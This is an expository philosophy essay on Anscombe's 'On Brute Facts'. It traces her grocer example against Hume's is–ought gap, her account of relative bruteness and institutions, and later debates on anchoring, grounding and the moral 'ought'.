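# Anscombe's grocer: debts and institutional facts in "On Brute Facts"

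## Hume's test of truth and the debt for the potatoes

*On Brute Facts* (1958), by G. E. M. Anscombe, is a four-page paper about what it is for one person to owe another money. According to her entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anscombe (1919–2001) was a student and translator of Ludwig Wittgenstein and a research fellow at Somerville College, Oxford, when the paper appeared. The paper bears on the old ethical question of whether a statement about what someone ought to do can follow from statements of fact. The American philosopher John Searle also used it as a starting point for his theory of institutional facts.

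In Anscombe's example, she orders potatoes from her grocer, who delivers them and sends a bill. She imagines replying that truth is agreement with either relations of ideas, such as that twenty shillings make a pound, or matters of fact, such as that he has delivered the potatoes. She tells him that her owing him money is neither, so the word "true" does not apply to it, and he must not jump from an "is" to an "owes".

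No grocer would accept this argument, but it is harder to say which step is wrong, because the customer takes each one almost unchanged from David Hume.

### Where the customer's speech comes from

Hume, the Scottish philosopher, made both moves in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, the section that opens Book 3 of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740; Hume Texts Online edition). He writes there that reason discovers truth and falsehood, and that a thing can be true only by agreeing with the relations that ideas have to one another or with "real existence and matter of fact". Arithmetic is the usual example of a relation of ideas, because one settles a sum by comparing the ideas in it, without looking at the world. Matters of fact are how things stand in the world. Philosophers call this division Hume's Fork. It is enough for the customer's argument, although most specialists regard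 it as a crude simplification of what the *Treatise* contains, according to Millican (2017) in *Hume's Fork, and his Theory of Relations*. Millican himself thinks the *Treatise*'s more elaborate theory is confused.

Hume then considers whether vice could be a relation or a matter of fact. To test the first possibility, he describes a sapling that grows from an oak's seed, overtops the parent tree and kills it. Hume says that every relation between a murderer and the parent he kills holds here too, yet nobody blames the sapling. If vice were a matter of fact, we should be able to find it by examining a wilful murder from every side, but we find only passions, motives, volitions and thoughts. An observer finds the vice only by looking into his own breast, where he feels disapproval.

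Hume ends the section with his remark about "is" and "ought". Writers on morals, he observes, spend some time saying what is and is not the case, and then suddenly every proposition contains an "ought". Hume says this "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", so the writer should explain how it can be deduced from others that are entirely different. Later philosophers turned the remark into a stronger thesis, the is–ought gap, which holds that no statement about what anyone ought to do follows from statements of fact alone.

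It is doubtful whether Hume meant that much. *Hume on is and Ought* (1962), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, rejects the reading and lists people who held it, including A. J. Ayer, Iris Murdoch and R. M. Hare. Hume's text gives the article some support. In the same section, he tells his reader that when you call an action vicious, you mean only that you have a feeling of blame on contemplating it, and he counts having that feeling as a matter of fact. Anscombe does not discuss this, and her customer argues from the reading of Hume that her contemporaries knew.

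Nothing in Hume's reasoning limits it to murder, although he was writing about vice and virtue and never argued against bills. Anscombe remarks in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958) that his objection to deriving an "ought" from an "is" applies equally to deriving an "owes" or a "needs". In a note to the section, Hume asks whether property, right or obligation is even intelligible "without an antecedent morality". He plainly expects the answer no, which puts debts in the same category as vices.

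### What Oxford philosophers made of it

In the 1950s the most prominent heir to this way of thinking at Oxford was Hare, a fellow of Balliol College. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains the central distinction of his first book, *The Language of Morals* (1952), between descriptive and prescriptive meaning. A statement has descriptive meaning to the extent that the factual conditions for using it correctly determine its meaning. It has prescriptive meaning if it entails an imperative, either alone or together with factual statements. "She ought to pay" entails "Let her pay", and anyone who sincerely agrees that she ought to pay must want this more than anything that conflicts with it. Moral statements may have both kinds of meaning, but their prescriptive meaning makes them moral judgements rather than reports.

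Hare joined this to the logical rule that no imperative conclusion follows from premises that contain no imperative, and he thought Hume's remark was based on that rule. On this view, a moral argument needs two kinds of premise. In *The Language of Morals*, Hare (1952) calls the major premise a principle of conduct and the minor premise a statement of what one would in fact be doing. He advises keeping value-words out of the minor premise.

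Philippa Foot, an Oxford friend of Anscombe's, criticized the general position in *Moral Arguments* (Foot 1958). She reports that, on the views she was opposing, value terms have the special function of expressing feelings, inducing attitudes, or commending. Her other main target was the American philosopher Charles Stevenson, for whom the link between a person's factual beliefs and his moral judgement is psychological, because it depends on which beliefs happen to cause which attitudes in him. Stevenson and Hare disagreed about a good deal, but both held that a moral word adds something other than a fact once all the facts are in.

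Anscombe's paper appeared in this setting, in the January 1958 issue of *Analysis*, a journal of short papers. The titles of two other pieces in that issue, "Imperative and Deontic Logic" and "The Autonomy of Morals", give some idea of what people were arguing about. *Modern Moral Philosophy*, her much longer and more famous essay urging philosophers to give up the notion of moral obligation, appeared the same month in *Philosophy*. That essay also includes the grocer case, in two paragraphs that Anscombe describes in a footnote as an abstract of a paper "forthcoming in *Analysis*".

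### The argument

Anscombe begins by conceding to the customer that owing the grocer consists in no facts beyond the order, the delivery and the bill. She adds that this holds in the context of institutions such as buying and selling, which the statement of the debt does not describe. Someone who examined the transaction as Hume examined the murder would find these facts, but no additional fact that is the debt.

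Hume's reader now expects the conclusion that the debt is not a fact about the transaction at all. Anscombe spells out the thought that would take him there. If the debt consists in no further facts, it seems that one of two things must hold:

- (a) to say "I owe the grocer" is only to say that some such facts as these hold; or
- (b) to say "I owe the grocer" is to add something non-factual to the statement that they hold.

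The customer's speech depends on (b), and so would an account of "owe" modelled on what Stevenson or Hare says about "good" and "ought". Option (a) appeals to a tougher-minded philosopher. It treats the debt as a kind of shorthand, so the conclusion only repeats the premises and there is no jump from "is" to "owes".

Anscombe then turns to one of the premises, that the grocer supplied the customer with potatoes. The customer had no doubts about this, but the only facts she could give for it are that she ordered the potatoes and that he brought them to her house and left them there. If the reasoning about the debt is good, it is good here as well, and "he supplied me" either means only that he brought some potatoes and left them, or adds something non-factual.

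The analogues of (a) and (b) both fail. If the grocer leaves the potatoes and, by his own arrangement, somebody who has nothing to do with the customer soon takes them away, he has brought them and left them but has not supplied her. So "supplied" doesn't mean the same as "brought and left", and the analogue of (a) is false. The missing ingredient isn't a further event either. In the ordinary case, where no one takes the potatoes back, he supplied her when he left them, and Anscombe says it would be absurd to add that he also did so when he did not send for them again. The analogue of (b) fails because nobody thinks that a customer who reports a delivery is expressing a sentiment about it or telling anyone what to do.

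Laid out in order, the argument runs:

1. The debt consists in no facts beyond the order, the supplying and the bill.
2. Whenever a statement is true in virtue of certain facts and no others, then either it says only that such facts hold, or it adds something non-factual.
3. "He supplied me with potatoes" is true in virtue of his bringing them and leaving them, and no further facts.
4. Yet it does not say only that, and it adds nothing non-factual.
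5. So the principle in 2 is false.

Without that principle, the first premise no longer gives us reason to doubt that the debt is a fact, because a description can say more than the facts that make it true and still be factual.

Anscombe leaves the general principle in 2 unstated and writes only that "it seems that we must say one of two things". But she needs some such principle, or the dilemma would not apply to "supplied". Her argument is therefore a refutation by counterexample. It removes a reason for denying that debts are facts but does not by itself prove that they are. That is probably enough, because the surprising thesis was the customer's, and the customer's whole case for it was the Humean test.

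If she tried to save the test by giving up the delivery as well, and allowed as facts only that a man carried a sack to a door and put it down, she would be rejecting her own example of a matter of fact. She would also have to give up "You sent me a bill", since a piece of paper with figures on it is not yet a bill. The test was meant to pick out something peculiar to morals, and it no longer does so if it excludes deliveries and bills along with debts.

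### The missing premise

A more careful defender of Hume would set aside the question of truth and object that the inference from "I ordered the potatoes and he supplied them" to "I owe him" is missing a premise. In *Anscombe's Relative Bruteness*, Sparks presents this objection and identifies the missing premise as an ethical one, that customers owe fees for the orders they receive. Sparks answers for Anscombe that this is the institution in the background, not an assumption of the argument. People know that they owe money for potatoes without having premises about commerce.

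If the inference to the debt needs a linking premise, so does the inference from "he brought them and left them" to "he supplied me". The obvious candidate is that whoever brings goods to a customer's house and leaves them there supplies her with them. The case of the vanishing potatoes shows that this is not always true. Even if someone found a true premise to replace it, the need for that premise would not make supplying non-factual, so the need for a linking premise is no reason to think owing is non-factual either.

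Another version of the defence holds that the premises already contain a hidden "ought". *'Is', 'Ought' and the Voluntaristic Fallacy* (2009) considers the inference "What they are doing is evil, therefore they ought not to do it" and the standard retort that "evil" was never a pure "is". One could say the same of "ordered", since ordering goods from a shop means taking on a liability to pay for them. That may be right, but then what the customer called a list of plain facts included a liability from the beginning.

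Charles Pigden, who defends the is–ought gap, uses formal logic to reach a conclusion close to Anscombe's. In *Snare's Puzzle/Hume's Purpose*, he treats the gap as a thesis about logical consequence only. The logician Arthur Prior found counterexamples to the simple version of this thesis. For example, "Tea-drinking is common in England" entails "Either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be ..." But the inference is just as valid if "are hedgehogs" replaces "ought to be shot." Pigden therefore restricts the thesis to conclusions in which the moral word affects whether the inference is valid, and in that form it can be proved.

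But the proof holds for any word outside the vocabulary of logic, not just moral words. No substantial conclusion about hedgehogs follows from premises that do not mention hedgehogs, yet nobody infers that there are no facts about hedgehogs. By the same rule, "owes" does not follow from premises without "owes", and the same is true of "supplied". If the gap amounts to no more than this, it is compatible with the customer owing the money.

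### Debts and the motive to pay

The best reply on Hume's behalf is that "owes" guides action and "supplied" does not. A customer who learns that the grocer supplied some potatoes has not yet learned what to do, whereas one who learns that she owes him money seems to have learned just that. Before he discusses murder, Hume argues that morals "produce or prevent actions", that reason alone can do neither, and that morality therefore cannot come from reason. The speech to the grocer leaves that argument out. Hare held a version of it all his life. In a lecture of 1992, printed in *Ethics*, edited by Allen Phillips-Griffiths, he says that a statement like "The door is locked" guides action only when combined with a general prescription, such as not to try to open locked doors. If "owes" guides action and "supplied" does not, then "owes" may well contain a non-factual element that "supplied"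 lacks, in which case Anscombe's parallel between them fails.

*On Brute Facts* has no explicit reply to this. Its text does allow the answer that the argument was about whether the debt is a fact, which is a different matter from whether that fact moves anyone to pay. Anscombe draws this distinction herself in *Modern Moral Philosophy*. After saying that owing the grocer could be one of the facts that make a person a bilker (someone who evades paying what he owes), she adds in brackets that the consideration will naturally have no effect on her actions unless she wants to commit or avoid acts of injustice.

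Anscombe makes the point at more length about plants. A plant needs a certain environment in the sense that it will not flourish without it. Hume would say that this all depends on whether you want the plant to flourish. Anscombe replies that the plant needs the environment either way, and that your wishes affect only whether its need has any influence on what you do.

The way debtors talk supports Anscombe. Saying "I owe him the money and I have no intention of paying" is discreditable but not muddled, and people who say it are usually telling the truth about both the debt and their intention. On Hare's theory, a person who talked that way about what he *ought* to do would be using the word in a weakened sense or would be psychologically unable to act on it, but "owe" needs no such explanation.

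Hare could have accepted the grocer's debt as a fact. He warns against value-words in the minor premise, but asks only that there be "definite tests (not themselves involving evaluation)" for whether the premise is true. Debts have such tests, and shopkeepers apply them daily. "I owe him for the potatoes" can then count as a fact, like the locked door, and all the guidance comes from a principle such as "Pay what you owe". That principle remains in dispute, and with it the step from owing to what one ought to do, which Anscombe treats separately.

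Some will still feel that "owe" differs from "locked" because a person who understands it already has some idea of what it requires of her. Foot's paper, published in October of the same year, suggests that even this difference would not help the customer. Her example is "rude". The word expresses disapproval, and people use it to discourage behaviour, but they cannot apply it at will. On Foot's account, behaviour is rude if it causes offence by indicating lack of respect, and someone who admits that a piece of behaviour does this cannot deny that it is rude. She argues that a conclusion with all the marks of an evaluation here follows from a premise with none. Her claim is stronger than Anscombe's, since Anscombe allows that in exceptional circumstances the order, the delivery and the bill would not amount to a debt. But if Foot is even roughly right, a word's power to guide action does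 not show that it adds something non-factual.

Foot does allow that a man may reject the whole practice of calling things polite and rude, in which case arguments with him about etiquette "would not so much break down as never begin". A customer could take the same line about debts. She would have to tell the grocer that she rejects buying and selling on credit, instead of telling him that "I owe you" is neither true nor false. That position would be hard to take after ordering the potatoes.

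## What makes one fact brute relative to another

If the debt for the potatoes is a fact, but not an extra one alongside the order, the delivery and the bill, then it must be related to them in some other way. Anscombe describes this relation with the word "brute", which she uses only comparatively. Other philosophers often call a fact brute when nothing further explains it, or when it holds whatever customs people have. For Anscombe, when someone asserts a description, such as "she owes the grocer five shillings", the facts that are brute relative to it are those that make it true or false "in a proper context".

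The same fact can therefore be brute relative to one description and not to another. The potatoes give three steps:

- That the grocer carted potatoes to the customer's house and left them there is brute relative to his having supplied her with them.
- That he supplied her with them is brute relative to her owing him the money.
- That she owes him the money is brute relative to her being solvent.

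The last step holds because a person is solvent if she can pay what she owes, so her solvency depends on what she owns, what others owe her and what she owes them, including the grocer. A debt hardly makes anyone solvent, but the definition includes the words "or false", and a large enough debt can be one of the facts in virtue of which "she is solvent" is false. Anscombe declines to ask whether any facts are brute relative to the carting. Searle later wanted a single bottom level of facts, but Anscombe's account does not need one.

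### The six points

The definition contains the word it is meant to explain, since the brute facts must also be "more 'brute'" than the fact in question. Anscombe supplements it with six relations that "at least sometimes" hold between a description, A, and the descriptions xyz of facts that are brute relative to it. For example, A could be "she owes the grocer for potatoes", and xyz could be that she ordered them, that he supplied them and that he sent a bill.

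1. For A to be true, some set of facts from a certain range must hold, but it need not be this set. She might instead have filled a bag in the shop and asked the grocer to put it on her account. One can indicate the range only roughly, by giving a few varied examples.
2. The description A exists in the language only given a certain context, which Anscombe calls the institution behind A. The descriptions xyz may or may not presuppose the same institution. "Sending a bill" presupposes buying and selling, but "supplying potatoes" does not.
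3. A does not describe the institution behind it.
4. If that institution exists and some set xyz from the range holds, then A holds "in normal circumstances". This phrase too can be explained only roughly, through sample cases that are unusual enough to make A false.
5. A person who asserts A is not also claiming that nothing unusual was going on. But if someone asks for a justification of A, then in normal circumstances xyz is an adequate one, and no further facts verify A.
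6. If A entails another description, B, then xyz does not generally entail B. But xyz does entail B when combined with the statement that circumstances were normal as far as descriptions like A are concerned.

Anscombe illustrates her sixth point with the supplying of the potatoes rather than the debt for them. "He supplied me with potatoes" (A) entails "the potatoes came into my possession" (B). "He had potatoes carted to my house and left there" (xyz) does not entail B, because someone might have taken them away at once. B does follow from xyz together with the fact that the circumstances were normal for being supplied with goods. So A is not an abbreviation of xyz, since A entails B and xyz alone does not.

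### Where the institutions belong

Anscombe accepts that the debt consists in these facts in the context of our institutions, but says that we must "bracket that analysis correctly". She means that, in the context of our institutions, the debt consists in these facts. It would be wrong to say that it consists in these-facts-holding-in-the-context-of-our-institutions, because the hyphens make the institutions part of what the debt consists in.

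She compares this with giving someone a shilling. The statement "I gave him a shilling" needs the institution of money and the currency of the country, or very similar institutions, to be "the kind of statement that it is", although it does not describe them. Without such institutions, handing over a small metal disc would not be a payment.

Anscombe has to leave institutions out of what the debt consists in, because otherwise she could not say that it consists in no facts beyond the order, the delivery and the bill. Institutions also could not distinguish the debt from those facts, since something is an order or a bill only in the context of institutions.

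Part of Anscombe's reasoning is weak. "I owe the grocer five shillings" does not describe the institution of buying and selling, but it does not describe the order or the delivery either, and she says the debt does consist in those. So we can't conclude that the debt doesn't consist in something just because the statement leaves it out. Her remark about the kind of statement is more helpful. The institution makes it possible to say that someone owes money, and the order and delivery make that statement true in a particular case.

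Philosophers have recently argued over a similar question about the social world. Epstein (2019), in *Anchoring versus Grounding*, imagines a judge trying Ratko Mladić for ordering the 1995 Srebrenica massacre. The defence could argue that Mladić did not order it, or that ordering such a massacre is not a war crime. The first argument concerns what Epstein calls the *grounds* of the fact that Mladić is a war criminal, which include what he did and the armed conflict in which he did it. The second concerns the conditions for being a war criminal. Epstein says that treaties, court decisions and customary practices *anchor* these conditions, and that anchoring is a different relation from grounding. Schaffer (2019), in *Anchoring as Grounding*, replies that anchoring is a kind of grounding, so the treaties and practices are also among the grounds.

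Epstein's and Schaffer's examples are war criminals and dollars, so applying their terms to Anscombe's grocer is an extrapolation. At first sight, Anscombe agrees with Epstein, since the order and the delivery ground the debt and the practice of buying and selling anchors it. Schaffer would prefer the hyphenated analysis.

But Epstein's main argument does not obviously help her. He argues that a social kind can have members in possible worlds where its anchors are missing. There could be war criminals in a world without the Geneva Convention, and in a world that never had people, pigs would still be unkosher. By Epstein's account, Schaffer accepts this and offers two explanations of it:

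- Being a war criminal is really a relation between a person and a rule, and the rule can belong to our world even if the person does not. In the same way, the fictional Hagrid can be taller than the real Schaffer.
- The treaties only fix the definition of the term "war criminal", and are no part of what makes someone a war criminal.

Epstein rejects the first because properties such as being a lamp do not seem to be relations to a set of standards. He objects to the second because the foods Americans treat as taboo, including dogs and certain rodents, were a social kind before anyone had a term for it.

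A debt seems harder than a war crime to attribute to a society that lacks the relevant institution. Anscombe's fourth point requires the institution behind the description to exist, and it would be strange to say that a woman in a society without money owed her neighbour five shillings for potatoes. Someone on Schaffer's side could ask why, if there is no debt without the institution, the debt does not partly consist in it. Anscombe could answer that a condition can be necessary for a fact without being something the fact consists in, and cite the case where the grocer has the potatoes taken away again. He has supplied the customer only if he does not send for them, but his not sending for them is no part of what he did in supplying her.

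Anscombe's quarrel with Hume doesn't depend on whether Epstein or Schaffer is right. Epstein says that Schaffer accepts the intuitive distinction between the two questions before the judge, and denies only that there are two metaphysical relations. If Schaffer is right, a full account of the debt includes people's habits of buying and selling. Those habits are also matters of fact, so the account still contains only matters of fact. Hume could have accepted this. According to *Epstein on Anchors and Grounds*, Epstein treats Hume's view as a theory of anchoring, in which the anchors are social practices and people's beliefs that these practices are mutually beneficial.

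### Supplying without selling

Anscombe seems to contradict herself about supplying. In the body of the paper, she says that a set of events is "the ordering and supplying of potatoes" only in the context of our institutions. But in her second point, she says that "supplying potatoes" does not presuppose the institution of buying and selling.

The two remarks are compatible if supplying depends on some institutions but not on that one. For example, a quartermaster supplies soldiers with potatoes without selling them any, but he still relies on a shared understanding of whose potatoes they are and who is to have them.

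In *Anscombe on Brute Facts and Human Affairs*, Wiseman (2020) says that learning about the complex social relations of the higher primates might convince us that some of their behaviour really is supplying. This supports the reading above, since apes have no shops and the remark would make no sense if supplying presupposed commerce.

The drawback of this solution is that it makes "institution" a very broad word. Buying and selling is an institution in the everyday sense, but the background to supplying may be only the ways that creatures living together provide for one another. Still, Anscombe probably intends the broad sense, since she introduces the institution behind A simply as the context that A presupposes.

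### Films, prisons and normal circumstances

Even with the institutions in place, the order, the delivery and the bill may not amount to a debt. Anscombe supposes that the customer and the grocer are making an amateur film. The customer says "Send so many potatoes", and the grocer sends them with a bill, but both are acting. The customer may even eat the potatoes afterwards, because the grocer has said she can keep them, or because he doesn't care and the question never comes up.

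Anscombe contrasts the film case with a customer who suddenly loses all her goods and goes to prison, perhaps through no fault of her own. She cannot pay, but she still owes the money. Unlike the film, her misfortune does not change the character of the sale, though it does affect her solvency, the description one level up. Circumstances are normal or exceptional only in relation to a particular description. In the film case, for example, there is no debt, but if the grocer lets the customer keep the potatoes, they do come into her possession.

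The film differs from a sale because of the arrangement to film, which other people can find out about. Anscombe says that the customer's intention does not make the difference, "if we think of intention as purely interior". A customer who orders potatoes in the usual way has bought them even if she privately tells herself that she is only acting, and an actress who says her line while thinking about dinner has not bought any. Anscombe's rule is that what ordinarily amounts to a transaction is that transaction, unless a special context gives it a different character.

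Anscombe argues that the meaning of "owe" cannot include the absence of every special context, because for any such context one can imagine a further one that changes its significance. Suppose the grocer agreed to appear in the film only if the customer really paid for the potatoes. Then the customer owes him after all, unless that agreement was also a scene in the film. Since the list of contexts has no end, "supplying" cannot mean leaving potatoes in the absence of the listed circumstances. One could say only that it means leaving them in the absence of anything that would stop this from being supplying, which Anscombe says "is hardly an explanation".

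Yet people know that their grocer has supplied them. Anscombe says that exceptional circumstances "do not come into consideration without reason". Usually there are none, and most of those that exist soon come to light, but because some don't, deception is always possible. Sparks calls such circumstances defeaters. He argues that to know the grocer has supplied them, customers must not believe that a defeater holds, but they need not believe that none does. Most customers have never wondered whether their grocer was acting in a film. It is plainly not hard to know that a grocer has made a delivery, as it would be if customers had to rule out every defeater first.

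The fourth point has some content, though it may still look circular. If "normal circumstances" are those in which nothing stops xyz from amounting to A, the point seems to be only that xyz amounts to A except when it doesn't. That would be useless as a definition of A, but Anscombe does not offer it as one. Its content is enough that people who have heard a few examples can go on to new ones. They will agree without further instruction that whether the sale was a scene in a film matters, but rain on the day of the delivery does not. The fifth point adds that a customer who denies the debt must give a reason to think the case exceptional, whereas the grocer need not show that it was normal. That might be unreasonable if exceptions were common, for example if half of all apparent sales were scenes in films.

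Hlobil and Nieswandt (2016), in *On Anscombe's Philosophical Method*, find the same approach in several of Anscombe's other essays. She argues that a puzzling notion cannot be analysed without circularity, and then explains the notion by describing the practices in which people use it. They say she describes promises from within the circle rather than breaking out of it. "Normal circumstances" fits this pattern, though the method will not settle every dispute. If half the potatoes are rotten, the customer and the grocer may have to argue about whether he has supplied what she ordered.

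### Evidence, justification and explanation

The film shows that brute facts do not entail the description they support, and the sixth point shows that the description does not reduce to them. A fact can also be good evidence for a description without being brute relative to it, as an example from Sparks shows. Suppose an honest witness says that Anscombe owes her grocer. It may be reasonable to believe in the debt because of the witness's statement, but the statement is not brute relative to the debt, because only the order and the delivery explain why she owes him anything.

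Sparks therefore defines one fact as brute relative to another when belief in the first explains belief in the second and is enough to justify it. The second fact need not always result from the first, and the first must not include a list of exceptions or a description of the institutions.

He acknowledges that Anscombe often seems to mean something more metaphysical, namely what a fact consists in. Her text supports both readings. She asks what the debt "consists in" and speaks of facts "in virtue of which" a description is true, but she also calls these facts an "adequate justification".

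The readings differ in a case where everyone forgets the transaction. Suppose the customer loses her memory after the delivery, and the grocer loses his records and forgets her too. Nobody now has a belief about the debt to justify, but she still owes him the money, and the debt still consists in the order and the delivery. This suggests that the metaphysical reading is more basic. The order and the delivery justify belief in the debt because the debt consists in them, which is not true of the witness's word. Sparks comes close to admitting this when he requires brute facts to explain the debt. But he is right that Anscombe is also interested in what a person must check before saying that she owes money, and an account of what debts consist in would not settle that.

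In a footnote, Sparks adds that relative bruteness is not transitive. "Taller than" is transitive, because if Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carol, Ann is taller than Carol. Sparks doesn't use the grocer's case to illustrate the point, but it can be used that way. The carting of the potatoes is brute relative to the supplying, the supplying to the debt, and the debt to the customer's solvency. But someone who asked why the customer was solvent would learn nothing from hearing that a man had left potatoes at her house.

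The exceptions help explain why. Each step holds only in normal circumstances, and what is normal for one step can be exceptional for the next. A grocer who hands a slice of apple to everyone entering his shop supplies them with fruit, and people ordinarily owe a grocer for fruit he has supplied. But these slices are free samples, so handing them out does not ordinarily put anyone in debt. Sparks thinks the two ends of such a chain are still related in some important way, but not by relative bruteness.

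### Describing what people do

Wiseman treats relative bruteness as a relation between facts and descriptions of human affairs, and applies it to human action in general. Anscombe had written in *Modern Moral Philosophy* that moral philosophy should wait for an adequate philosophy of psychology. Wiseman thinks relative bruteness helps make such a philosophy of psychology possible.

Wiseman explains what turns leaving potatoes into supplying them by looking at the lives of the people who use the word "supply", rather than at the grocer's mind. Chiara Pellegrini quotes her in a special journal issue introduced by Codognato and Dozzi (2024), *Anscombe and Practices*. Wiseman says that supplying is not "merely leaving stuff somewhere for another to find". In her view, the word reflects human needs and interests, and using it requires at least a partial grasp of what is good or desirable for human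 beings.

Aucouturier (2022), in *Human action*, begins with a similar case from Anscombe's book *Intention*. A man pays his gas bill just by handing two bits of paper to a girl. A full account of what this involves would be enormously complicated, yet a child can report it. In the grocer example's terms, handing over the paper is brute relative to paying the bill. Aucouturier argues that to call something a human action is to describe what happens in a particular way, and that human actions are not a special class of events. *G. E. M. Anscombe and the Problem of Consciousness* cites Anscombe's later remark that no physical investigation of what goes on in a man could reveal whether he is signing a cheque, a petition or a death warrant. One would also have to know about the world he lives in.

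On Wiseman's reading, nobody can use the word "supply" without some idea of what is good for people. A follower of Hume might use this against Anscombe, arguing that "he supplied me with potatoes" was perhaps never a plain statement of fact. But a person can need that idea to learn the word without recommending anything each time she uses it. Someone who disapproves of smoking, for example, can still truthfully report that a shopkeeper supplied a smoker with cigarettes.

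## From owing to what one ought to do

A customer who admits that she owes the grocer five shillings may still ask whether she ought to pay him. In *Modern Moral Philosophy*, Anscombe uses the grocer as the first of three cases to analyse Hume's remark about "is" and "ought". She thinks the remark was "bringing together several quite different points", so she considers the transitions from "is" to "owes", "needs" and "morally ought" separately. She defends the first two and agrees with Hume about the third.

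### Three transitions

For Anscombe, the order, the delivery and the bill justify saying that the customer owes the money, but they do not strictly entail it, because exceptional circumstances could always make a difference. Someone who defines the is–ought gap as a thesis about what facts logically entail can therefore maintain that the gap exists, even for debts. Anscombe rejects only the stronger idea, which she calls "ludicrous", that nobody can legitimately conclude from such facts that someone owes money.

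Anscombe illustrates "needs" with a plant and its environment, and calls the inference from what the plant is like to what it needs "not at all fishy". What people want is more closely tied to their own needs than to a plant's. Anscombe says that people can fail to want something they judge they need, but cannot go through life never wanting anything they judge they need. This is a fact about wanting, and she thinks Hume's reasoning leads people to mistake it for a fact about the meaning of "need".

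The ordinary "ought" belongs with "needs". Machinery ought to be oiled, in that it runs badly without oil. Anscombe thinks one can say in the same unemphatic way that a man ought not to bilk.

She then imagines a follower of Hume who grants all this and objects that "morally ought" still cannot be inferred from any "is". She agrees, because she thinks the moral "ought" no longer has any real meaning. Hare also rejected the inference, but he did so because he thought the moral "ought" had a prescriptive meaning that factual premises could not supply. For Anscombe, the word suggests a verdict on what someone has done, and a verdict needs a law and a judge. People who believed that God's law required the virtues had both. Their descendants gave up the belief but kept the word and its solemn tone. She compares them to people who have abolished and forgotten criminal law but still call one another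 "criminal" with special feeling. A philosopher like Hume in that society might conclude that a peculiar sentiment gave the word its sense.

It follows that "morally ought" cannot be inferred even from other "morally ought" sentences. Anscombe says that an argument of the form "All men are F, Socrates is a man, so Socrates is F" is valid only when a real predicate replaces "F", and she denies that "morally ought" is one. Hare's arguments from a principle and a fact have this form, so on her view they only look valid. The problem therefore affects all premises, not only factual ones. She recommends dropping the expression and asking whether an action is, for example, unjust or untruthful.

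Later critics have disputed her history. Irwin (2023), in *The Philosophy and History of the Moral 'Ought'*, points out that Thomas Aquinas distinguished what a person owes by law from what a person owes because virtue requires it. Francisco Suárez, a later Catholic theologian, held that divine law adds an obligation to a duty that already exists. If even believers in divine law did not use "ought" to mean "commanded by God", the word need not have lost its meaning when the belief declined. Pigden, in *Anscombe on 'Ought'*, raises a similar objection from British Christian moralists of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. One of them, the clergyman Ralph Cudworth, thought the difference in meaning between "ought" and "commanded by God" so obvious that he used it as a premise.

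Irwin also doubts that "ought" has a special moral sense. He imagines Beth and Clara both telling Albert that he ought to take care of his health. When he asks why, Beth reminds him that he wants to be a snooker champion, and Clara says that his young children depend on him. Beth's reason is prudential and Clara's is moral, but both seem to answer the same question. If so, Anscombe may have conceded too much to Hume, because whatever justifies the ordinary "ought" might justify the moral one too. Irwin seems right that she asserts that the moral "ought" is empty more than she argues for it. But he does not claim to have done the harder task of showing which facts would support a moral "ought".

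### From owing to injustice

Because Anscombe does without "morally ought", she has to use more specific words to connect the debt to the customer's conduct. The customer's debt is one of a set of facts that are brute relative to "she is a bilker". The debt alone doesn't make her a bilker, since someone who means to pay on Friday also owes money. Bilking is a kind of dishonesty or injustice, and Anscombe lists it with theft, slander, adultery and the punishment of the innocent. She says that for the moment she is using all these words in a merely "factual" way, despite their strong associations. She has no definition of justice, except that it concerns actions that relate to someone else.

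Failing to pay a debt is unjust only in normal circumstances. Anscombe contrasts this failure with having a man judicially punished for something he clearly has not done, which she says no circumstances or consequences could make just. Ordinary property claims can lapse, as a man's claim to his machine can if blowing it up would divert a flood. Whether a particular delay in paying a debt is unjust has to be decided "according to what's reasonable", and she says examples are the only guide to this.

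Suppose the customer is a bilker and therefore unjust. Anscombe still wants an explanation of why an unjust man is a bad man, and she says that nobody can yet give one. It would require an account of what sort of characteristic a virtue is and how virtues relate to actions. That in turn requires an account of what a human action is, and of how motive and intention affect its description. She does sketch how Plato and Aristotle would argue:

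1. People build up virtues and vices by acting on them, so an act of injustice tends to make a man bad.
2. A man's flourishing, as a man, consists essentially in his being good.
3. Anything that can flourish needs what makes it flourish.
4. So a man needs to perform only just actions, and in the ordinary sense he ought to.

Anscombe finds a "huge gap" in this reasoning, and doubts the notion of flourishing most of all. She finds it hard to believe that a man who is poor, hungry, friendless and in pain is flourishing because he is just. She also accepts that a person can reasonably ask whether he might ever need to commit an injustice. In a hard case, one man will say that we ought to commit an injustice because we can't get what we need any other way, and another will simply say that such talk is disgraceful.

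Pigden argues that only Anscombe and philosophers like her, who hope to reach conclusions about what to do from facts about injustice, need this explanation. Emotivists and prescriptivists believe that there are no moral facts to explain. An intuitionist might agree that unjust acts are bad but think that nothing deeper explains why they are.

He also thinks they will not find it, because on his view the only "oughts" that follow from facts are hypothetical ones and reports of a society's norms. If a neighbour's lawnmower needs oil, it follows only that he ought to oil it if he wants to use it. He may be happy to let his grass grow, or he may be hoping for an insurance payment. Similarly, someone who bilks too openly will lose her credit, but that supports only the advice "Bilk discreetly if at all!"

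Pigden considers the reply that people can be brought to see what they need and will then want it. If everyone needed to be just, "you ought to be just if you want what you need" would apply to any rational person. He answers that "there are sleek and prosperous scoundrels enough". Peter Geach, Anscombe's husband and philosophical ally, later wrote that men need the virtues as bees need stings, even though a bee may die by stinging. Pigden objects that an individual bee would be better off without a sting. Similarly, shops that give credit need most of their customers to pay, but a particular customer might do better by not paying.

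This is a serious objection to the argument from flourishing, which Anscombe had already admitted was incomplete, but it does not count against the debt. Pigden does not dispute that debts are facts, since he speaks of true "bridging principles" that would turn Anscombe's transition from "is" to "owes" into an entailment. He objects that a person who does not care about justice has been given no reason to pay, and Anscombe concedes this in her bracketed remark about bilking.

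### The debtor without work

If a man orders goods from the grocer, receives them and then loses his job, the usual facts still settle that he owes the money, even though it is not obvious that he must pay. The grocer can forgive him the debt, which would be impossible if losing his job had already cancelled it. Anscombe takes the same view of her customer who goes to prison and cannot pay.

So his hardship is relevant to whether he must pay, not to whether he owes the money. Suppose one neighbour says the unemployed man must pay however hard it is for him, and another says that nobody should press him for it. Both assume that he owes the money, since otherwise there would be no debt to disagree about.

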